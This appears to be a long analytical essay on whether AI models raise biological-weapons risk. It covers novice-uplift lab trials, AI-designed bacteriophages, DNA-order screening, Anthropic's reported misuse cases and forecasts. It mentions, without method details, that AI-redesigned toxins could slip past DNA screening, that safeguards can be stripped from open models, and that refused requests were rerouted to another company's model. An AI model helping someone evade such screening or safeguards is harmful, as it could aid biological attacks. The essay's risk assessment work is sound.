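*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices were right about three and a half times as often with LLMs as without. In the laboratory study, the best estimate is that novices with LLMs succeeded 1.4 times as often as those without. The two studies used many of the same models, so differences in model ability cannot explain much of the gap.

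The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire through hands-on mentorship, not by reading. A beginner who has read that a sample must stay sterile may still not notice when a sleeve passes over an open dish. The trial offers some support for this explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, presumably because videos show the movements instead of describing them.

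YouTube's popularity is also evidence that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it once was. Revill and Jefferson had argued that information technology was partly eroding this barrier, and beginners can now watch techniques they once needed a mentor to show them. The cell culture results fit their argument. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. LLMs also seemed to help most with this task. If tacit skill were the whole explanation, LLMs should have helped least with cell culture and most with the parts of cloning that people can do on a computer.

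The models did badly on those parts. To succeed at cloning, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 LLM users as having requested the correct materials. But many had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a method that could work.

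Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole LLM group. If the models had led all 60 people who requested materials to a correct plan, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, which is twice as many as did and nearly a third of the group. This is a rough upper estimate. The true number would probably be lower, because people who identified a correct plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Even with a correct plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical difficulties or a lack of time stopped most of them.

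The cloning failures also help to explain the main result. Fourteen LLM users and nine internet users produced the virus, but only four of the fourteen completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine. The LLM group was ahead on two of the core tasks and lost its lead on the third. With so few people, chance alone could explain the lost lead, even if the LLMs gave no bad advice.

The way beginners phrased their questions may have added to the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than those of 2026 do. The later models also no longer make several of the mistakes that caused participants to fail the cloning task. But in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, models still did comparatively badly on questions that required judging which approach an expert would prefer.

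Participants may also have used the models poorly. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph, although a model might be able to assess from an image whether cells look healthy. The true share may be lower, because the count did not cover images sent to Claude. Use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text). But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, since what people asked may have mattered more than how much they asked. Over time, LLM users came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

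The last explanation is that eight weeks was too short. An attacker could work for a year, and with more time the LLM group's faster progress might have led to more completed tasks. But the internet group would also have had more time, and if the models mainly saved people a few days of searching, that group would have caught up. We would need a longer trial to find out which would happen.

Wrong advice is the best supported of these explanations, because the notebooks record the mistakes. It is also the problem that better models are most likely to fix, so it is risky to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what AI can do for beginners.

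### Were novices the right people to test?

Many biosecurity researchers worry more about people who already have some training than about novices. They can make better use of an LLM, and may lack only one or two things that it could supply. If they gain from a new model before novices do, a government that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get its warning late. Past cases support this concern. The anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a US biodefence researcher. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme also had members with graduate degrees, but it failed, which shows that a degree is not enough.

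Novices matter because there are so many of them. Suppose they outnumber trained biologists by a thousand to one, and the same small share of each group wants to carry out an attack. The biologists are then the greater danger as a group only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible when a novice's chance is close to zero, but not if AI raises it to even a few in a thousand. Trials with novices would show whether the number of capable people was about to grow enormously, while trials with experts would give an earlier warning.

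Novices were the right choice for judging the policy of 2023. The executive order and the MIT exercise both concerned non-experts, and Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards covered people with basic technical backgrounds, which fairly describes the science undergraduates who made up most of the trial's participants. A trial of experts would not have tested the claim that had alarmed legislators. But the choice of novices gives no reason to think that the danger from experts is small.

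One of the trial's senior authors acknowledged in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, and that many of the trials still needed would be substantially harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work could be dangerous. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. A trial could account for this by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with an LLM and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

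### No repeat with newer models

No one has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, or a controlled trial of experts in the laboratory. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as something for the future. The best direct evidence on novices therefore comes from models that companies have since replaced several times.

Time is a bigger obstacle to running such trials than money. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. But it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers released four new leading models while participants were in the laboratory. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each new model are still informative. As an example of what a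 future trial might find, it gives a gain of 15 percentage points, which is about the smallest gain that a trial of the same size could reliably detect.

Meanwhile, researchers have written better tests of planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores models on designing the kind of work that most of Active Site's participants failed at, but it does not measure whether the models' designs improve results in the laboratory.

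A novice might also avoid doing the lab work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes someone who designs an experiment with AI and has it carried out by trained staff or by a cloud laboratory, a company that runs customers' experiments on automated equipment. Most of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues measured would then disappear, and what the models can do on paper would matter much more. The novice would instead have to get the request past people who might ask what it was for. No published trial has tested how often such requests would succeed.

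## Was attention aimed at the best-supported dangers?

In 2023, legislators worried about AI and biological weapons focused mostly on chatbots guiding untrained people. The executive order also covered skilled people using biological design tools and sellers of made-to-order DNA who do not check their orders. Researchers have since found that chatbots give users large gains on written tasks but only small gains in laboratory work. The evidence on design tools and DNA orders is harder to compare because hardly any of it comes from trials with people.

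### Forty thousand molecules

The best-known demonstration with design software, from 2022, involved chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, normally used its software to find useful molecules and avoid toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues set it to look for toxic ones instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software rated as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The team later briefed the White House's science office.

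The demonstration showed that people who already design drugs with AI could easily turn the same software to harmful ends, but not that anyone could make the new molecules or that they would be as toxic as predicted. The team responsibly chose not to make or test any of them, which left those questions open. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software on this evidence.

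A list of new poisons is also of little use to someone who cannot make existing ones. The result provides very little evidence about pandemics, because a chemical cannot reproduce or spread from person to person.

### The study that the order commissioned

In March 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, released *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the study that the executive order had called for (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). The committee examined what tools trained on biological data add to what people can already do, and did not assess chatbots. It considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

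| Task | Could the tools of early 2025 do it? | Possible scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design toxins and other simple molecules | Yes | Probably local |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | They might predict a few relevant traits | Epidemic or pandemic |
| Design a virus from scratch | No | Epidemic or pandemic |

The tools were therefore best at the task that threatened the fewest people. The committee attributed this to a lack of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, was trained on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Researchers have no comparable collection linking viruses' genes to their behavior. Public databases hold more than 15 million genomes of the virus that causes Covid-19, but scientists have measured the relevant traits for only a small fraction of them. How easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes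 people also depends on many genes and on the host.

Even a good design exists only as a computer file until someone makes and tests it. The National Academies judged that design tools can reduce the number of designs that need testing, but do not remove the need to make and test them.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government watches for specific developments and reviews the risk when one occurs. It regarded new data as the earliest sign of a new ability. The executive order's reporting rule for biological models had instead used computing power, which was a poor gauge if the committee was right. A model trained on a new set of measurements could be better at predicting what makes a virus dangerous than a much larger model trained on sequences alone.

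The committee also found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological design tools, because most studies had looked at general chatbots. It cited the MIT classroom exercise and the experiments by RAND and OpenAI as examples.

### New viruses that infect bacteria

Six months later, the committee's account of what AI could design was already partly out of date. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues), which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026, reported the first complete genomes of working viruses written by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), the models generated about 700,000 designs, the researchers made the 285 most promising, and 16 worked. Some of the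 16 attacked their bacteria more effectively than the natural virus used as the template.

Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses were more than 90% similar to known ones, so they were not designed from scratch in the National Academies' sense of working without an existing example. But the committee's statement that AI had not yet overcome any hurdle beyond designing molecules was no longer true. One of the triggers in the committee's if-then strategy was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can copy itself. Sixteen of 285 attempts succeeded, or about one in 18, which is close enough to that trigger to justify a review of the risk.

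The step from these viruses to a dangerous human one is still large. The researchers could quickly see which designs worked, because a working virus leaves clear spots in a dish of bacteria. No such quick test exists for how a virus spreads among people. The researchers had also excluded viruses that infect plants and animals from the model's training data. Pappas points out that this precaution was largely voluntary and that other people have already adapted the open-source model to new tasks.

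Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas it was unclear whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to the full ability within six months or a year. Berke was also unsure whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it, or could do so from data on related ones. If related data were enough, withholding the most sensitive data would protect less than it seems to.

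### Fewer failed designs

Design tools may matter sooner in a less dramatic way, by sparing skilled people a lot of laboratory work. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked in 2022, and that about half did by 2025.

If each design works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a team would have had to test about 3,000 designs in 2022 but only five in 2025, so a few people can now do a job that once needed a large laboratory. At the bacteriophage study's success rate, the team would need to test about 52.

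Kaelber argues that something similar is happening with changes to existing viruses. Kaelber's example is a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the outer coat of a harmless virus for gene therapy, so that the virus reached a tissue in mice that it normally would not. State programmes, companies and some university laboratories could do work on this scale. Kaelber concludes that AI already lets moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses, but not invent new viruses or make them without biological supplies.

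This is an informed judgement, but it goes beyond the examples. The company's staff were specialists, and they still needed months. Their protein only had to stick to its target, whereas an altered virus must also keep all its other functions. None of Kaelber's examples compared moderately skilled people working with and without the tools, and the evidence on chatbots had the same gap in 2023. The evidence on design tools is stronger in one respect, because the designs have worked in laboratories.

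This gap in the evidence is hard to close safely. The direct way to test whether an AI tool can make a pathogen more dangerous is to use it to create one, which nobody should do. Experiments with harmless stand-ins give only indirect evidence, and a success such as the one with bacteriophages can be interpreted in very different ways.

### Checks on DNA orders

Anyone who wants to turn a design into a living thing needs DNA, and most people would have to order it. In 2017, according to Transformer, scientists built a horsepox virus, which is harmless to people, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. They had no malicious intent, and they did not need AI to show that a virus could be built this way.

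The screening of DNA orders already had a weakness, and AI has added another. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reported in October 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of a toxin could probably get past the software that DNA sellers use to check orders. It also reported that Microsoft's team had spent ten months working with others on a fix, which they sent to sellers around the world. The finding came from computer simulations, so it did not show that the redesigned toxins would have worked.

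Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that the repaired software was effective against the design tools now in wide use. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current tools may struggle to produce a working protein that escapes detection. But the software mainly looks for resemblance to known threats, and they warn that it will fail if future tools can design working proteins that resemble nothing known.

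An article in Lawfare calls the US government's emphasis on screening already insufficient because AI can produce unknown proteins. The evidence does not yet support such strong criticism. Sellers who don't screen are also a much larger and older weakness, since buyers don't need AI to get past them. In early 2026 no US rule required anyone to screen, and Steph Batalis of Georgetown told Transformer that an attacker might not need to evade the checks at all.

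Compulsory screening would have its own problems. CSET, Batalis's research centre, held a panel on the executive order in June 2024. The panellists thought it would be hard to decide which sequences should raise an alarm, since the same sequence may be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. Sellers also have little guidance on which customers have a legitimate reason to order a flagged sequence. These problems are reasons to write the rules carefully, but they do not weaken the case for having rules.

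### "Nothing to do with AI"

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Batalis agreed that governments would get the most for their money by closing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefence. Kaelber, who takes AI design tools more seriously than many biologists do, similarly concludes that the best defence against near-term AI threats is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. The National Academies also recommended more disease surveillance and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

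The argument is convincing because such measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI, while a chatbot filter protects only against people who use that chatbot.

But the danger could be growing in AI models even if the best remedies lie elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises a discussion among more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. Participants agreed that the most practical measures lay outside the AI model, including checks on DNA orders, but they also thought that tests were falling behind the models. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Gaps in DNA screening have been known for two decades and change slowly, while LLMs can go from failing a test to outscoring specialists in a year or two. This is why LLMs should still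 be tested, even if the results are most useful for deciding how urgently to improve safeguards outside the model.

LLMs may also change who can use design tools. A journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience, writing for the publication Transformer, tried AlphaFold's public database and could make little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people will soon put their questions to an AI agent that runs the specialised tools and explains the results in plain language. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Pappas that future agents might coach non-experts in biological design.

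Both were making forecasts, but the ability is already emerging. GPT-4 could operate chemistry tools in 2023 when a tester connected them, and Claude Mythos 5.1 now designs RNA sequences better than most specialists. On SecureBio's DNA design test, the models that Anthropic tested in early 2026 could produce sequences that worked or sequences that passed screening, but none could reliably produce sequences that did both. If agents become good at this kind of work, the concerns about chatbots and design tools will merge. An agent could not supply the missing laboratory skill, though, and its user would still have to obtain the DNA.

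### Where the emphasis fell

The three concerns did not receive attention in proportion to the evidence for them:

| Concern | Strongest evidence | Main uncertainty | Attention in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots guiding novices | Large gains on written tests, from 2025 | Whether novices gain much in the laboratory | Most of the public debate and all the main studies |
| Design tools in skilled hands | Working AI-designed bacteriophages, from 2025 | Whether AI can design a more dangerous human virus | A commissioned study and a duty to report |
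| Weak checks on DNA orders | Sellers that do not screen, known since 2006 | How many attacks screening would prevent | A condition on federal research money |

Public debate emphasized the dangers in nearly the reverse order of the evidence for them. Chatbots received the most attention when nobody had yet measured whether they gave any uplift, while the failure to screen DNA orders, already an established fact, received less. Part of the reason may be practical. A handful of companies run the leading chatbots and can change them quickly, so legislators can call on those companies to act. Most design tools are open-source, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

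The executive order was better aimed than the debate around it. Its firmest biological rule covered DNA purchases, where the evidence was best, and it ordered a study of design tools, where the evidence was thin but the possible harm was greatest. CSET notes that the order contained the first federal screening requirement, after years of voluntary guidance. Alarm about AI therefore helped to produce a measure that biosecurity experts had long wanted for other reasons, which suggests that the attention was not simply misdirected. But because the screening requirement was part of an order about AI, it lost its legal basis when the next president rescinded that order.

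Research was less well balanced. The studies of LLMs were worth doing, but researchers did too little else. When the National Academies assessed design tools, its committee had to rely mostly on what biologists knew about viruses and data, because hardly anyone had tested how much the tools would help an attacker.

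## Has anyone been found misusing AI to make biological weapons?

As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have used AI in a biological attack. In October, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The closest known cases to misuse are five that Anthropic described in September, in which people used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic did not accuse any of them of trying to make a weapon.

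### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology cases were these:

| Research | What concerned Anthropic | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | The work would take place at a military institute | Filters blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
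| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The work could produce a virus able to cause a pandemic | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Funding application on how the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | The findings could also help someone strengthen a virus | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venoms, and software to improve on them, for new painkillers | Some of the molecules could lead to paralysing agents | Helped build the collection and the software |
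| Redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The user wanted their identities kept vague in progress reports | Helped with the redesign and the reports |

Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. It called the users "working scientists" and said it was not asserting that they intended harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, repeats both points. Anthropic's clearest evidence was that people had hidden their locations to use Claude from countries where the company does not offer it.

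Outside experts disagreed about how suspicious this was. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, pointed out that the pathogens in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them (quoted in Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Military institutes also study infections to protect their own troops. Koblentz thought the hidden locations could point to a secret programme, or to scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. He said nobody could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme.

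Anthropic replies that research looking innocent proves little. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This is a fair warning, but it cannot replace evidence, because no scientist could prove their innocence if innocent-looking work were treated as a possible disguise. Koblentz suggested better evidence, including the researcher's publications, the source of funding, and signs that the country has an active weapons programme.

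The cases are also weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows how the scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic's filters had confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical. Drafting an application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but it doesn't carry out the research. None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic took the cases as evidence of state-linked research with possible military uses, and wrote that they did not show that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer.

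In 2023, senators worried about untrained people misusing AI, but these users had training, institutional affiliations and, in some cases, access to laboratories. If these cases support any concern, it is about skilled users.

Some of the coverage was much more alarming than the report. The headline of Elgan (2026), *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, made a claim that Anthropic had explicitly avoided, and the first weapons the article describes are missiles. Gounder was more careful but wrote that Anthropic had blocked "five concerning chats". Anthropic's filters did not stop the smallpox-family application and barely interfered with the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. Gounder also described the smallpox-family project as an attempt to make viruses better at dodging immune defences, but according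 to Anthropic, the scientists planned to remove a gene and confirm that this weakened the virus.

Anthropic chose these five cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such research is. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 it found concerning, and a single search cannot show whether the number is rising.

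### What police and courts have found

Police have caught people using AI to plan violence, but the cases that have become public involve other weapons. MI5 chief McCallum said the agency had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might use it to make biological weapons.

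Investigators in India allege that a man accused in a car bombing that killed 11 people had used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets (Small Wars Journal, *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual*, 2026). Police in North Carolina arrested a woman in October 2025 for allegedly using ChatGPT to research lethal combinations of prescription drugs to give her estranged husband (NTD, *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband*, 2025). He has since sued OpenAI (PowerTalk 1460, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). If the allegations are true, some people who want to kill consult chatbots, but neither case involved a biological agent.

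The biological weapons cases that reach court often involve ricin, a poison from castor beans that cannot spread from person to person. In October 2026, a US grand jury indicted an Ohio man for possessing it (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). An Arkansas man received an eight-year sentence after a tip in January 2024 that he was making it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Winslow Man Sentenced to 8 years in Federal Prison*).

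Ricin cases are a poor guide to what AI adds, because people made ricin before chatbots existed. In September 2020, a woman in Quebec made it at home and mailed it to President Trump and eight Texas law enforcement officials, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. Extremists also share instructions directly with each other. The leader of a white supremacist group pleaded guilty in 2025 to sending such instructions, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Leader of White Supremacist Group Pleads Guilty to Soliciting Hate Crimes* (2025).

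Court records could also omit the use of AI. To convict someone of possessing a toxin, prosecutors do not have to show where the person learned to make it, so they might never mention a chatbot.

### Why are biological attacks so rare?

Biological attacks were rare long before AI. The database that RAND used in 2024 lists 36 in fifty years, and other counts are lower because their definitions of an attack are narrower. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* lists only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The other attacks it lists, including an attempt to influence a local election with salmonella, killed nobody.

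One explanation is that few people have the skill and the means. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. One of them, Matt Sharkey of RAND, estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 of about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students were technically capable, and that about a third of those, or 6,000 to 10,000 people, would work out the method on their own.

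Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry, and ended with 40 to 70. He assumed that one in ten of them knew how to do the hardest step, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough.

These estimates are rough guesses, but they lead to different conclusions about AI. If Sharkey is right, thousands of people could already attempt an attack and almost none do, so a lack of skill cannot be the main reason attacks are rare. If Montague is right, so few people are capable of an attack that their scarcity is enough to explain why attacks are rare. AI could supply missing knowledge, but not equipment or privacy. If it gave everyone in these groups the knowledge they lacked, the number of capable people would roughly triple under Sharkey's assumptions.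 Under Montague's, it would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

Another explanation is that very few people want to cause this kind of harm. If so, AI would make little difference unless it led more people to attempt an attack. It might do so by making an attack look achievable, and Olvera suggests that large economic shifts could leave more people disgruntled enough to consider one.

The practitioners Olvera interviewed gave much weight to another reason: contagious diseases make bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and cannot vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. Bombs and guns are cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI makes some of these alternatives easier too, so Olvera thinks it has not yet much changed which weapons attackers choose. Anthropic's report fits this view. In one of its six cases involving conventional weapons, people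 built a guided rocket and tested it in the field.

This argument applies best to attackers with a limited goal, and not to a doomsday cult, which might see an uncontrollable disease as an advantage. Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass casualties, and after its anthrax attacks failed, it released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Its history suggests that a lack of skill can hold back the few groups that are motivated, even if most violent people never consider biology. Better technical help from AI could matter a great deal for such groups.

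### Four quiet years

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the public has had capable chatbots for four years without a known AI-assisted biological attack. If fatal attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Olvera's count of one fatal attack in roughly forty years is a rate of 0.025 a year. The table shows how likely four years without a fatal attack would be if AI had raised that rate.

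| Effect of AI | Fatal attacks per year | Chance of none in four years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 90% | – |
| Doubles the rate | 0.05 | 82% | 60 |
| Raises it tenfold | 0.25 | 37% | 12 |
| Raises it fortyfold | 1 | 2% | 3 |

The last column shows how many years would have to pass without a fatal attack before the probability of such a run fell to 5%. Four years without one are good evidence that AI has not raised the rate to one fatal attack a year, but they are compatible with a tenfold increase. Someone who initially thought "no effect" and "tenfold" equally likely should now put the chance of "tenfold" at about 29%, down from 50% but still too high to dismiss the danger.

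Even this calculation overstates the case for reassurance. Models began to outscore virologists only in 2025, and counting only the last year and a half raises the 29% to 42%. An attacker who started work in 2025 might not have finished yet. The rate of 0.025 is also based on a single attack, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The risk also depends on how much harm each attack does, and a single pandemic could do more harm than many anthrax letters.

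Safeguards might also have prevented some attacks. Companies strengthened them because they were worried, so that worry could be part of the reason no attack has happened. But nobody has publicly identified an attack that a safeguard stopped. Anthropic's filters blocked or limited two of the virus projects, but the company does not claim that those scientists meant harm. The platform behind the mosquito-borne virus application also began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. If refusals often send people to other models, one company's safeguards can explain only part of the absence of attacks.

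### What would count against the danger?

A sceptic can object that, under this reasoning, no evidence could ever show that the danger is small, because an attack would prove the danger real and the absence of attacks would only prove that the safeguards work. The objection is fair against anyone who argues this way. It doesn't show that the danger is small, but it does mean that people who believe in the danger need to say what they expect to see before an attack happens.

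Failed plots are the most useful thing to watch because they are more common than successful attacks. Suppose police normally uncover three biological plots a year, or about 12 in four years. If AI doubled the number of plots, they would uncover about 24. Chance alone would produce a total that high less than 1% of the time. A doubling of fatal attacks could go unnoticed for decades. If capable models spread for several years and the number of plots stayed flat, that would be evidence against the idea that AI leads more people to attempt attacks. For the comparison to work, police would have to look equally hard throughout and record whether each suspect had used AI. The AI Threat Assessment Centre that MI5 launched in 2026 could help keep such a record.

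How far the plotters got also matters. If those who used AI kept failing at the same steps as those who did not, the models would not be removing the obstacles that matter. Chat logs from a seized laboratory showing that a model solved the problem that had stopped the suspect would be stronger evidence of danger than any benchmark.

Open models offer a way to test the claim that safeguards are preventing attacks, because people can strip the safeguards from them. If the claim is right, serious attempts should start to appear among people using open models once those models are capable enough. Several years without any would suggest that something else, such as a lack of motive or laboratory skill, is the main thing preventing attacks.

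Laboratory trials could provide evidence sooner. The case for a large danger from LLMs would be much weaker if large trials of the newest models, with their safeguards off, found that neither novices nor trained biologists got meaningfully further than people with only the internet. Equally, sceptics who believe that a lack of practical skill will always stop beginners should change their minds if beginners with AI start finishing the laboratory work.

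Expert opinion cannot substitute for evidence of misuse. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think the risk has already risen with people who only expect it to, and evidence against one view would not necessarily refute the other.

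## Did the forecasts come true?

Nobody will know for decades whether estimates of the risk of an attack are correct, but the dates of some forecasts about AI and biology have already passed. The most influential forecast in 2023 came from Amodei, who told US senators that July what AI models might be able to do within two to three years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked experts and practised forecasters when models would match virologists on a written test and how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Models did better on the test than most respondents expected, but helped less in the laboratory.

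### What Amodei predicted

In written testimony, Amodei described a "substantial risk" that AI systems would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces" needed to cause biological harm "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He added that this "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale attack. His spoken remarks, as quoted by Fox News, were blunter: they omitted the condition about guardrails and used "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks in place of "could greatly widen".

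Taken literally, the written forecast is almost impossible to disprove, because a risk can be substantial even if the harm never happens. Its condition about guardrails is less of a problem. Guardrails limit what a model will do for a user, and researchers can test models without them to see what they are able to do, which is what Amodei's claim was about. His two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and that whole period has now passed.

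His phrase "missing pieces" is less clear. He probably meant knowledge, since he had just been discussing what people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. But the number of capable attackers grows only if people can also use that knowledge in a laboratory. Knowledge, practical ability and wider access therefore need separate scores.

His forecast about knowledge mostly came true, and sooner than he predicted. OpenAI's o3 was outscoring most virologists by April 2025, three months before his forecast period began. A year later, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which beat every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. The model still got nearly half the questions wrong under the test's strict marking, and providing "all the missing pieces" is a higher standard than beating specialists. The closest thing to evidence for "all" comes from work cited by Chan and colleagues,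 which found that leading models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus from made-to-order DNA.

The evidence on practical ability went against his forecast at two years. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, just as his forecast period began, with the models' safety filters off. Only four of the 77 people using the models finished the core tasks, far fewer than would have if the models had supplied everything a beginner lacked. There is no such evidence at three years, because nobody has published a similar trial of the models released over the following year. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, so participants might have done better in a trial at three years.

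Nobody has shown that the range of capable attackers has greatly widened. The absence of attacks doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which was about how many people could carry one out, not how many would. But the trial found no large increase in the number of capable beginners, and Gounder notes that the users in Anthropic's five cases of worrying research were scientists. The best support for the forecast is Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic hedged that judgement, and Amodei is its chief executive.

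### A threshold five years early

Amodei's forecast about knowledge looks better when compared with what specialists expected. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if LLMs reached various levels of ability.

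| Situation | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Most of the experts thought that LLMs would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute reported in a summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that o3 had already matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. These experts were wrong by at least five years about a test in their own field. Two years before them, Amodei had made a much closer forecast by extrapolating from the general pace of AI progress.

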